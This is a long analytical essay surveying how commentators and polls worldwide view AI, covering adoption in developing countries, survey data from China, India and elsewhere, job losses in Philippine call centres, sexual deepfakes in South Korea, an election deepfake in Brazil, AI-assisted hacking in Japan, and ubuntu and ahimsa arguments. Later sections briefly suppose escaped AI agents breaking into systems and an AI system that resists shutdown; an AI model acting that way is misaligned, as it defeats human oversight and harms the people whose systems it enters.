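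Many places also lack the infrastructure AI requires. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two thirds have no dependable internet. The World Bank wants governments to fix this first. But schools would benefit from electricity whether or not they used AI, so being behind in AI is partly a result of being behind in other things.

### Whether latecomers catch up

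Gill uses the Industrial Revolution to argue that falling behind causes lasting loss. When it began, Britain was about four times richer per person than India, and by the end of the twentieth century it was ten times richer. But Britain ruled India for much of that time, so the comparison can't show the effect of late adoption alone. A critic of digital colonialism could use the same numbers to argue that who controls a technology matters more than how early a country gets it.

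Other latecomers did catch up. Japan and South Korea industrialised long after Britain and became rich. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 but had 50,000 kilometres by 2025, about six times the European Union's total in 2023. Many Chinese people went straight from cash to mobile payments without owning a credit card.

"Losing ground for good" can also mean either a gap that stays the same size or one that keeps growing. Suppose AI raises a country's growth rate from 4% to 5% a year. If the country adopts AI five years late, it will remain almost 5% poorer than it would have been, but the gap will stop widening once it adopts. The gap keeps growing only if the delay also lowers later growth, for example because customers and skilled workers have already gone elsewhere.

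A company trying to build frontier models could well fall behind permanently, since AI now helps to build its successors. But the World Bank advises most developing countries against trying to build them. It recommends small, cheap, ready-made tools adapted to local needs, and a clinic that waits two years for such a tool will probably get a better one for less money. The argument about falling behind permanently is therefore weakest for the kind of adoption the World Bank recommends. The strongest counterargument is that training staff, collecting data in local languages and learning which tools work all take years, so a country that waits for better tools may not be ready to use them.

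### What regulation costs

The World Bank tells governments to begin with voluntary industry standards and to apply existing laws if the standards fail. India had already taken a similar approach in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which proposed no new AI law and listed "innovation over restraint" among their principles.

India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 had the same emphasis. India called it the AI Impact Summit, whereas the first meeting in the series, held by Britain in 2023, was the AI Safety Summit. The change also has Western precedent. France dropped "safety" from the title in 2025, and at that meeting Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. India still kept safe and trusted AI as one of seven working themes.

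The benefits of AI were in dispute even at the summit's venue, the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* records a panel there on whether AI would narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The speakers included Johannes Zutt of the World Bank, the Nobel laureate and poverty researcher Michael Kremer, and Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who specialises in AI regulation.

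The World Bank's own report identifies legal and ethical concerns, and the lack of frameworks for handling them, as key barriers to adoption, which weakens the premise about regulation. This fits the Qiushi commentator's argument that clear rules make companies more willing to invest. Rules can be too heavy, but a country with none may adopt AI more slowly than one with a few clear rules.

The premise also conflates two kinds of regulation. Licensing every hospital chatbot would slow adoption in Nigeria, but limiting the training of frontier models in California would not, at least directly, because Nigerian clinics could keep using existing models. Slower progress at the frontier might even give latecomers time to catch up, as Mint noted about India. Gill's advice to ignore the debate about extinction makes sense for a ministry with a dozen staff, but people in poor countries still have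 a stake in the outcome because extinction would kill them too.

### Who spreads the argument

Gulf newspapers quickly passed on the World Bank's warning. In the United Arab Emirates, The National reported it in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Oman Observer's *Embrace AI or be left behind* is labelled "Opinion", but its opening nearly matches that of Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, which credits the news agency AFP. The Oman Observer piece is therefore probably agency copy, like the ANI story about Vance, and not an Omani opinion.

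*Artificial Intelligence Narratives*, by Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, looks more closely at how governments and companies promote AI. Its researchers mapped public arguments about AI and data in Brazil, India, Turkey, Sudan and El Salvador, mostly in 2024. They found little optimism outside Turkey, where the ruling party, the opposition and even the football federation presented AI as unbiased and able to solve many problems by itself. The researchers thought organisations used this image to deflect accusations of bias or backwardness, while many Turks had frustrating or abusive experiences with the technology.

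In Brazil, both sides of the argument over regulation appealed to the fear of falling behind:

- The left-wing government and parts of civil society wanted Brazil to lead in regulating technology again, as it had with its internet law of 2014.
- The conservative Liberal Party wanted regulation soon so that businesses would have a secure environment in which to innovate.
- The free-market right said that regulation would hold the industry back.

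People who fear falling behind can support different policies. The Liberal Party and the free-market right both wanted a successful AI industry but disagreed about whether a law would help.

In India, the argument was mostly about deepfakes, after a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread in November 2023. The government said it was making the internet safe, and the Internet Freedom Foundation called the government's response confused. In Sudan's civil war, the army and its supporters claimed that genuine appearances by the rival commander Hemedti were AI fakes, until he toured several African countries. The researchers found no important narrative about AI in El Salvador, and no local debate about AI and jobs in any of the five countries.

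The Global Voices study is useful evidence that the Global South is not uniformly enthusiastic about AI. But Global Voices chose countries where democracy is under threat and looked for arguments about data and power, so its researchers were more likely to find discussion of deepfakes than excitement about farm forecasts. They list "If you don't use AI, you will fall behind" as an example of an American narrative.

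### What the polls measure

Most international polls find more optimism about AI in Asia, Africa and the Middle East than in North America and Europe. The most quoted figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. According to an essay in the American magazine Asterisk, the report shows that over 85% of Chinese respondents, but under 45% of Americans, see more benefit than harm in AI.

The polling company Ipsos conducted the underlying survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. In 2022, Ipsos had put China at 78% and the United States at 35%. Stanford HAI reports that China has risen nine points since then, so the Chinese figure should now be about 87%, which agrees with the essay. The essay's American figure is also plausible, since it requires a rise of less than ten points.

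The wording of the Ipsos question matters more than the arithmetic. Ipsos asked whether "products and services" that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, so someone who likes a translation app but fears superintelligence could sincerely say yes. Ipsos also polls mainly online, and its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban and educated than the population. Stanford says the 2025 Chinese data came directly from Ipsos and may not appear in the company's published reports.

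The same problem affects a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work. The Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that half of people in emerging economies think the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. This gap is much smaller than the one between China and the United States.

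Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) has better samples. Pew surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in 25 countries, not including China, and interviewed people face to face in countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. People who were more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any country surveyed.

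About half of Brazilians told Pew Research Center they were mainly concerned about AI, as in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece, so concern does not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. The lowest figures were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). But only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the low concern. In the Ipsos data, nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two.

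According to Stanford HAI, over 60% of respondents in India, South Korea, Nigeria and the Emirates expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans expect the opposite. Yet S&P Global (2026) found that two thirds of internet users in India and South Korea think AI might replace their own jobs. People may expect their country to gain and still worry about their own jobs. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

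### Chinese views on a pause

The best-documented survey of Chinese views on slowing AI covers an unusual group, students at the country's two most prestigious universities. In April 2024, researchers writing for China Brief's *Survey* questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. 35% agreed with a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43% disagreed. An earlier survey by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI found 27% support for pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% for pausing all research on large models.

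The apparent gap between China and the United States depends on the question asked. The Edelman figures in the table come from Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025).

| Question | China | United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | over 85% | under 45% | Asterisk, from Ipsos data |
| Embrace greater use of AI | 54% | 17% | Semafor, from Edelman |
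| Support a six-month pause | 27% to 35% | 51% to 61% | China Brief, from several polls |
| AI might replace my job | about half | about half | S&P Global |

Opposition to a pause coexisted with strong support for regulation. Among the students, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the government to regulate it. In Zeng's survey, 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services. These findings undercut arguments for light regulation that cite Chinese optimism. People may be relaxed about AI partly because they expect the state to control it. According to Pew Research Center, trust in regulators is also high in other optimistic countries, at 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia, compared with 44% in the United States.

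Only 17% of the students worried that AI could threaten the human race, and they ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction. But when asked which risks of AI itself concerned them most, they ranked existential risk near the top, behind surveillance. The students may also not have been fully candid. The survey was anonymous, but they gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and their support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched the government's position.

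### The last bus

The Asterisk essay argues that apparent Chinese enthusiasm for AI may be fear of being left out. The state restructured its industries in the late 1990s and had laid off more than 24 million workers by the end of 1999. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, in the north-east, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Many also lost the housing, medical care and social standing that their work units had provided. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in a decade.

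The essayist thinks people learned from this that change is unstoppable and that anyone who fails to adapt has only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality, in which people feel they must take every new opportunity because there may not be another. People once felt this way about English lessons, and then about coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent called OpenClaw installed, despite official warnings about its security.

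Polls cannot easily detect this motive, because a person who thinks AI is wonderful and one who thinks it is unavoidable may both agree that it is beneficial. The essayist points out that 95% of Chinese respondents in one survey were willing to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* also found workers who feared for their jobs in a country with little open hostility to AI. Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* reports that young people mostly want to know how to profit from it, which could reflect ambition or anxiety.

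The essay is convincing about the limits of the polls, but less convincing that the layoffs are the cause. Indonesians and Saudis are also enthusiastic about AI and have no comparable history of mass layoffs, so the layoffs of the 1990s can explain at most something particular to China. If they were decisive, attitudes in the north-east should differ from those in the Pearl River Delta. The essayist says the mentality has since spread to every region and class, which may be true but makes the claim hard to test. In the Ipsos data, Chinese respondents are also very excited about AI, and fewer than half say it makes them nervous. That counts against widespread fear, unless "nervous" is the wrong word for a worry about missing out.

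Gill, of the World Bank, tells countries that they must not miss another technological revolution. Chinese schools teach that the Qing dynasty missed the first one and suffered invasion and humiliation. People who believe that falling behind harmed their country may easily come to believe that it would harm their own careers.

### Whether the press makes people optimistic

The Chinese and Indian press is more positive about AI than the British and American press, and people in China and India are less worried about it than Americans are. Newspapers may have persuaded their readers, or may be reflecting what readers already think. Decades of fast growth, or something else, may also have made both journalists and readers hopeful.

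Carma's study compares the press and the public directly, but its figures need caution because the company's clients pay to understand this kind of gap between coverage and opinion. Middle East AI News reports that excitement among the Saudi public was 14 percentage points higher than in Saudi coverage, while trust was 10 points lower. If the press had simply persuaded people, they should not be both more excited and less trusting than the coverage. Loss of human control was the leading fear in coverage worldwide, while the public worried about fraud, hacking and deepfakes far more than the coverage suggested. However, the size of these gaps means little because the study compares percentages of articles with percentages of people.

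Some of Pew's results fit the idea that coverage persuades people. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But people who already like technology probably read more about it. In India, where so few adults have heard a lot about AI, cheerful articles in English-language newspapers can't have reached most of the population.

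There is better evidence for a shared cause. In *Across Generations in the Tech Race*, a National University of Singapore paper, Shan and Chua (2025) found that young people in mainland China view science and technology more positively than those in Hong Kong, Taiwan or the United States. That comparison cannot separate the effect of growth from that of the press, because young mainlanders have lived with both rapid growth and state-controlled media. But Shan and Chua also found that young mainlanders are more cautious than their elders. Both generations live under the same press system, and the older one saw its living standards improve much more. The generational difference therefore fits lived experience better than persuasion by the press, although young people may get their news from different sources.

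Surveys that follow the same people over time could better show whether the press shapes opinion. The warnings of September 2026 offer a good test, because newspapers in some countries covered them far more heavily than those in others. If concern rose mainly where coverage was heaviest, and among people who had seen it, that would be good evidence of the press's influence. The Ipsos, Pew and Edelman surveys all date from 2025, so they can only provide a baseline.

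## Jobs, fraud and other present harms

For many writers, AI risk means harm AI is already doing to specific people, such as a laid-off copywriter, a schoolgirl whose classmates fake a sexual video of her, or a customer whose driving licence hackers have copied. Someone using AI, such as an employer or a criminal gang, usually causes the harm, and the remedies come from ordinary law and policy.

Local conditions strongly affect which harms get attention. Filipinos do office work for foreign companies, so Philippine columnists write about jobs. In the months before Brazil's October 2026 vote, its commentators focused on fake videos of politicians.

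### Outsourced work in the Philippines

In *The promise of AI*, a column in the Manila newspaper BusinessWorld, Ng (2026) explains why the Philippines is more exposed to AI than its neighbours. China, Vietnam and Thailand grew by building factories. The Philippines fell behind in manufacturing and instead attracted business process outsourcing, in which foreign companies pay Filipinos to answer calls, keep accounts and write copy. The industry employs close to 2 million people. Ng thinks that it could grow massively if Filipinos adapt, but that a million people could lose their jobs if they don't.

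Ng is reassured by the textile industry, which employs millions of people even though machines now do most of the work. But that took two centuries, and most of the weavers who lost their work did not get the new jobs. If the call-centre industry recovers only after today's agents in Cebu have retired, they will gain little from the recovery.

Punongbayan reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* that the contact-centre part of the industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing it to 1.68 million. Punongbayan doesn't conclude that AI is harmless, because companies might have hired even more people without it, and worries most about entry-level hiring. A Stanford study of American payrolls found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because companies hired fewer of them.

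Punongbayan wants the industry to sell more specialised services, such as financial analysis and healthcare administration. These require knowledge that people often pick up in junior jobs, so the shift becomes harder if those jobs disappear first.

Other forecasts are much gloomier. Emmanuel Lallana of the University of the Philippines told Davao Today that AI agents could "wipe out" call-centre work if they live up to their potential, and cited one large company's projection of a net loss of 300,000 outsourcing jobs in five years. The article, *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, also gives an International Labour Organization estimate that 12.7 million Philippine jobs, or 27.7% of the total, are exposed to generative AI. The organisation expects many of these jobs to change rather than disappear.

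BIEN, a network of call-centre and digital workers, blames the way companies use AI more than AI itself. Davao Today reports that software now tracks agents' tone and pitch, and that agents have 170 seconds to finish tasks that they used to have 200 seconds for. An agent who meets the new target handles nearly 18% more tasks an hour. Punongbayan sees hope in a study in which AI assistance made customer-support workers 15% more productive, but workers may experience a gain of that size mainly as a tighter quota.

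### Sexual deepfakes in South Korea

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. In August 2024 the newspaper Hankyoreh exposed a channel on the messaging app Telegram where users could upload a photo of a woman they knew and get a sexual deepfake image of her within seconds. The channel had about 227,000 participants.

The table's count of sexual deepfake videos sent to South Korea's media regulator comes from The Korea Times' *Number of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026), and its justice ministry data come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfake crime indictments surge more than threefold in Korea*.

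| Year | Videos sent for review | People indicted | Cases sent to juvenile courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 42 | 59 |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 36 | 24 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 29 | 36 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 62 | 91 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 273 | 255 |
| 2026, January to August | 17,378 | 142 | 128 |

At the pace of its first eight months, 2026 would end with about 26,000 videos, more than in 2024, the record year. Indictments jumped a year after the videos did. This fits the complaint by Heo Min-sook, a National Assembly researcher, that the law always lags behind new technology.

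But part of the jump comes from a change in the law. Since October 2024, possessing or viewing such material has been a crime, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that a suspect meant to distribute it, according to The Korea Herald's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*. The table also can't show what share of offenders the state punishes, since one 15-year-old boy made 590 of these videos.

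Most of the people assigning blame in this coverage are officials and politicians rather than columnists. Kim Yong-min, a lawmaker in the ruling party, blames lenient punishment. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, says many young suspects treated deepfake videos as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise that making them was a serious offence. Nearly 62% of suspects in deepfake cases were teenagers. If Cho is right, longer sentences will do little to deter young people who don't know the crime is serious. Speakers at an Amnesty International forum in Seoul therefore asked for better education.

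They also blamed foreign platforms. Police sent these companies 26,697 requests for data and got answers to 58%, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Cho wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty under which countries help each other investigate cybercrime. In 2023, the Council of Europe invited the country to join.

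Hankyoreh's *디지털성범죄 법제도, 사후 규율→선제적 대응으로 바뀌어야* (2026) ("Digital sex crime laws must shift from punishing afterwards to acting first") reported a different demand from the same forum. The state now measures its success by arrests and deleted files, but critics want it to focus on stopping the videos from spreading and helping victims return to normal life. Offenders no longer need to film anyone, so a victim may first learn of a video from an acquaintance who has seen it.

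Jung (2026) reports in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* that a bill in Korea's National Assembly would go further and criminalise AI-generated sexual content about fictional people. The bill doesn't fit the framing well, because such content need not have an identifiable victim.

### A fake endorsement in Brazil

In July 2026, Brazil's Liberal Party held a convention to launch Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's candidacy for president. The party showed a video in which an AI-generated version of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, asked people to support him. Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest at the time.

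The Bahia newspaper A Tarde called the video an affront to the nation in an editorial, *O xadrez eleitoral* ("Electoral chess"). The editorial blames the party for testing the limits of the law, and says that a notice marking the video as a simulation makes no difference. The party defended the video by saying that it carried this notice and only repeated support the father had already declared in public. This reasonably answers the charge of deception, since a viewer who read the notice would not have come to believe anything false. The editorial's stronger objection is that a convicted man can appear on stage virtually to talk about politics while confined to his home.

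Brazil's Superior Electoral Court ruled by four votes to three that the video was not illegal early campaigning, because the party had addressed it to its own members. The dissenters said the video stopped being internal once the party streamed it live on social media. TNOnline's *Por maioria, TSE decide que deepfake deve ter grau de realismo* ("By majority, electoral court decides that a deepfake must be realistic") lists the court's three tests for an illegal deepfake. The content must be synthetic, it must be realistic enough to confuse a voter, and it must create or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person.

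In campaign advertising, a deepfake that helps or harms a candidate is illegal even if the person shown agreed to it. According to Último Segundo's *Eleições* (2026), other AI content must carry a clear label, and nobody may publish new AI content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. AI companies may not let their systems recommend a candidate, even if a user asks.

Several commentators think the main danger is that courts are too slow to deal with election deepfakes. OVALE's *Deepfakes e eleições* (2026) points out that a lie circulates in hours while a court takes days, and that near the end of a campaign a fake needs only to create doubt until someone disproves it. It adds that better fakes make it easier to dismiss a genuine recording, as Sudan's army did with its rival's appearances. *Deep fake, versão 2.0.26* (2026), by da Silva and Abramovay, asks whether Brazilian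 elections really have a VAR, football's video referee. An election lawyer quoted in Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação, fake news e deepfakes* (2026) calls the rules progress but wants faster procedures and closer technical cooperation with the platforms.

The 72-hour ban partly addresses this problem, because a court has to decide only whether AI made the content, not whether it is false. But people who want to deceive voters will not label their fakes, so the court still has to detect them quickly.

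Fake endorsements were the most frequent use of AI in the Brazilian election campaign, according to *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) ("How AI is influencing electoral disinformation in Brazil"), by the Mexican fact-checking site Verificado. It reports that some received millions of views, but view counts are not evidence that anyone changed their vote.

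### Hacked companies in Japan

Japanese companies reported 2,094 data breaches between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. They reported 830 of these in the first 16 days of October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* puts the leaked records at about 260 million, more than twice Japan's population.

Some of the stolen data could cause serious damage. Hackers took images of driving licences from the car-sharing service Times Car, and criminals could use these images to open bank accounts in the owners' names. After a break-in at GMO Internet, which rents servers for automated currency trading, some customers found trades they had not made. Toyo Keizai's *不正アクセス急増の深層* ("Behind the surge in unauthorised access") describes both cases.

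GMO's security subsidiary found that attackers had used Artex, a Chinese AI tool for testing computer defences. It traced the attacks to six servers that targeted Japan almost exclusively, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026). South Korea has also linked Artex to attacks on its own financial institutions.

Sekai Nippo's *サイバー攻撃対策 官民挙げて防御能力向上を* (2026) ("Cyberattacks: public and private sectors must strengthen defences together"), an editorial in a small daily with ties to the Unification Church, puts much of the blame on the companies. GMO had heard about a weakness two years earlier, fixed it only partly, and then took two and a half months to notice the intruders. The editorial calls on the government to block websites that publish stolen data and to get better at detecting attacks, possibly by monitoring domestic internet traffic. It acknowledges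 that both measures may conflict with the constitutional right to secrecy of communications.

The editorial also says Japan should prepare for attacks by states, citing Microsoft's statement that hackers linked to the Chinese government had used Artex around the world. In The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University sees no evidence so far of direct state involvement in the recent attacks and thinks the hackers want data to sell.

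Japanese editors blamed companies in this way before they brought AI into the argument. When hackers shut down the brewer Asahi's systems in 2025, the Yomiuri Shimbun's editorial, published in English as The Japan News' *Asahi Group Holdings* (2025), also called the company's defences inadequate, without mentioning AI. The 2026 editorial looks like an older complaint about careless companies, with AI added as the reason their weaknesses are now exposed faster.

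The economist Yukio Noguchi blames the internet's design more than individual companies. In *AI悪用のサイバー攻撃が急増* ("Cyberattacks that misuse AI are surging"), Noguchi (2026) argues that AI has exposed weaknesses the internet always had, and that society must rethink its dependence on the internet. If nobody can stop every attack, it is less reasonable to condemn a company for missing one flaw. In *弓矢で機関銃には勝てない* ("You can't beat a machine gun with a bow and arrow"), an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks blames open AI models, which attackers can modify, and warns against singling out Chinese ones. The executive recommends AI defenses, which Palo Alto Networks sells.

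Commentators also disagree about why Japan was hit so hard. Taniguchi (2026), in *日本へのサイバー攻撃が急増､AIが｢黒幕｣なのか？* ("Cyberattacks on Japan are surging: is AI behind them?"), argues that the Japanese language used to protect the country and that AI has removed this barrier. That is plausible for scam emails, but AI could write fluent Japanese long before the autumn of 2026, so the loss of this barrier does not explain a sudden jump in attacks in October. Kim Seung-joo of Korea University points to the rich, highly digitised companies in Japan and South Korea, but these have also been there for years. These conditions may explain why hackers chose Japan, but new tools like Artex better explain the timing.

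### Thirty-seven Pakistani columns

All four cases involve harms that were already in the news, so they can't show how much columnists worry about AI in general. In *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Pakistani Newspapers*, Abbas and Ashfaq (2025) found only 37 columns on AI published in Dawn, Pakistan Today and The Nation between January 2023 and January 2024. They classed 12 as positive, 9 as negative and 16 as neutral, a category that included columns calling for unbiased and accurate use of AI.

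Six of the nine negative columns were among the 11 that discussed AI's "risks and rewards" in general. Columns about particular uses were more favourable. Four of the five on law and order were positive, partly because the writers hoped that AI would speed up the courts, and none of the six on education was negative. The risks columnists named included lost jobs, political deepfakes and religious unrest caused by misinformation, which is an especially understandable fear in Pakistan.

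The paper's statistics are inconsistent. For the difference in tone between newspapers, the text gives a p-value of 0.095 and the table gives 0.96. The reported chi-square value of 7.917 with four degrees of freedom produces 0.095, so the table is probably a misprint. For the difference in tone between topics, the text gives 144 degrees of freedom and the table gives 14. The table is right, because eight topics and three tones give (8 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 14. The conclusion describes this difference as both significant and not significant.

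The small sample is a bigger problem than the misprints. The test on topics divides 37 columns among 24 combinations of topic and tone, an average of about 1.5 each, and a chi-square test is unreliable when most expected counts are below five. The pattern in the negative columns is therefore only suggestive, and Abbas and Ashfaq call the work a pilot study. The sample also predates the 2026 warnings, so it doesn't include Pakistani columnists' reactions to them.

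### The same harms with different remedies

Western writers name mostly the same harms, as the large content studies also found, though the victims seem to differ at first. A BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished in Ghana as *'I feel like I dug my own grave'*, is about Lisa, a Filipino single mother who lost her writing job after her employer had her edit AI-generated text. She says she and her colleagues trained the system that replaced them. Ng writes about the same industry but mentions no individual workers.

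But Davao Today also begins with a worker, a trainer who is teaching herself Excel formulas because she feels she has to compete with AI. The contrast is therefore between reporters, who interview people, and columnists, who generalise. Western coverage varies just as much. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes these jobs from the perspective of the American companies that pay for them.

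Writers can differ more on the causes. *Inside South Korea's Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine*, published by the American outlet Truthdig, blames a misogynist online culture more than careless teenagers. To enter some chatrooms, users had to supply a photo of a woman they knew, her age, job and place of residence, and an invented sexual story about her. Thoughtless fun does not explain this rule very well. But the article relies on Korean activists and Hankyoreh's reporting, so the disagreement is partly among Koreans.

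The remedies writers propose differ most, because they depend on whom a government can control. Timnit Gebru can ask American authorities to enforce existing laws against American AI companies. The Philippine government cannot make a foreign bank keep its call centre in Manila, so Ng and Punongbayan ask Filipinos to adapt. South Korean police have to ask foreign platforms for help. Brazil's electoral court can punish a Brazilian candidate no matter who built the software, so Brazilian writers demand much more from the state. European governments also depend on American platforms, which suggests that having little control over the companies matters more than being outside the West.

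### Preparing for larger harms

A country that focuses on present harms may be unprepared for larger ones. Police and courts mostly act after someone has been hurt and get better as they handle more cases, but a serious loss of control over AI might leave no chance to learn from the first case.

South Korea had such a warning in April, when Financial News' *National Security Strategy Must Be Overhauled for the Age of AI Hacking* (2026) described a turning point for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system and shown that it could exploit the flaw. By October, hackers were using AI to break into South Korean financial institutions. They used a different tool, Artex, but a government that waited for victims before acting would still have acted too late.

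On 1 October, Japan began "active cyber defence", which lets the police and the military enter an attacker's server and disable harmful programs. The system protects critical infrastructure, such as electricity and aviation, but it did not cover many of the companies that hackers stole from that month. GMO asked the government to use the new powers on its behalf, and the chief cabinet secretary would not say whether the government had done so, according to Mynavi News' *企業への不正アクセスが急増* (2026) ("Unauthorised access to companies surges").

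People who put present harms first can argue that a country needs the same institutions to deal with present harms and with loss of control over AI. Kyunghyang Shinmun's editorial board took a similar view when it treated the two as stages of one problem. The argument works well for cybersecurity. Japan now plans one team to warn vulnerable companies and another to help those already hacked. Both teams would also be useful against escaped AI agents, which can break into systems through the same flaws criminals use.

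The reply is less convincing for institutions that deal with only one kind of harm. A Brazilian judge's experience with campaign videos would help little against a system that resists shutdown. Power over foreign companies would help in both cases, but South Korea's experience shows that governments may have little of it. If South Korean police cannot get answers to two fifths of their requests to foreign platforms, their government will probably struggle to obtain a foreign laboratory's safety tests.

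## Religious and philosophical ideas in the commentary

Some columnists say that a country's religious or philosophical traditions give it a different, and perhaps better, view of AI, while those who write about call centres and hacked companies argue mainly from law and economics. *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (Asia Times, 2025) argues that cultural preparation will matter more than technology in steering superintelligence, and that China's Confucian and Daoist heritage prepares it better than most countries.

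One way to test such claims is to remove the traditional idea from an argument and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, a writer from another tradition could reach the same conclusion, though the idea may still explain why the writer cares about AI or why readers find the argument persuasive.

### Ubuntu and consensus

Ubuntu is a southern African philosophy that people often sum up as "a person is a person through other people". *From Rationality to Relationality* (Mhlambi, 2020), a paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues that AI does harm by violating the relationships that make people persons. Mhlambi focuses on automated decisions and says AI development has depended on a Western view of the person as a rational being. *Research summary* (Wright, 2020) explains the alternative, in which the effort people put into their relationships marks them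 as persons. On this view, better reasoning doesn't bring a machine closer to being a person.

Some writers use ubuntu to challenge the usual rules on consent, under which a company may collect data once the individual agrees. *Beyond a buzzword* (University of Cape Town, 2025) explains their objection that data about one person also affects others. For example, a man who uploads his DNA to a website reveals something about his sister, who never agreed. But an economist could make the same point without ubuntu by calling the sister's loss of privacy a negative externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction. *Beyond a buzzword* describes ubuntu as only one of several relational approaches, and an earlier version of the article describes such substantive uses of ubuntu as exceptions.

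Ubuntu makes more difference to Mhlambi's view of how fast developers should build AI. Berkman Klein Center's *What AI can learn from Ubuntu ethics* (2020) quotes Mhlambi as saying that building AI will often be slow, because it takes time to find fairness and consensus. Amodei wants a slower pace because frontier AI may be dangerous. If evaluators could show that a model was safe, his reason would disappear, but Mhlambi's would remain because the people the model affects would still not have agreed to it. It is hard to decide who has to agree. A village can talk until everyone accepts a decision, but the developer of a chatbot with a billion users cannot wait for all of them. Seeking consensus can also put pressure on dissenters.

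Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* uses ubuntu more loosely. It argues that imported rules are designed for countries with mature infrastructure, strong regulators and a domestic AI industry, and that AI governance in Africa must address power, participation and development. Those points do not depend on ubuntu, and the Sunday World column on South Africa's bargaining power, for instance, based its argument on minerals and market size.

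### Ahimsa and India's role

Ahimsa, the principle of not harming living beings, is central to Jainism and important in Hinduism and Buddhism. Gandhi made it the basis of a method of political resistance. On 1 October 2026, the day before Gandhi's birthday, the Indian newspaper Business Standard published *Ahimsa against extinction*, a column by Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary who chairs the commission that recruits India's senior civil servants. Kumar (2026) begins with Coxon's warning and says that few acts could be more violent than the extinction of humanity.

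Kumar warns about both superintelligence itself and its concentration in two countries, the United States and China. Kumar asks for a say in the rules rather than an Indian superintelligence, so the proposal mostly avoids the conflict between spreading frontier AI and controlling it.

Kumar points out that the rules in the European Union's AI Act depend mainly on how people use a system, but a system's abilities may grow after its release. A customer-service AI, for instance, might learn to find a company's mistakes and correct them on its own. Kumar suggests that India set capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight above each one, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous pathogens. Regulators would have standing authority to act quickly, as aviation authorities do when they discover a new safety risk. India would also pay for its own testing and help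 countries outside the American-Chinese rivalry cooperate on verification.

All of this would make sense without ahimsa. Gopal had already proposed Indian testing on other grounds. Even in arguing that India must not be a bystander, Kumar relies largely on material facts, including its population of 1.45 billion and its contribution of nearly 17% to global economic growth.

A stricter reading of ahimsa might lead someone to want India to give up autonomous weapons, which the column doesn't mention. Gandhi did not make non-violence conditional on his opponents' restraint, while Kumar considers it unlikely that either superpower will slow down alone and doesn't ask India to renounce anything. Kumar could also have used ahimsa to answer the objection that an accident is not violence, since a classical Jain definition includes killing through carelessness. That argument would fit a laboratory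 that builds faster than it can test.

### *Tianxia* and Chinese calm

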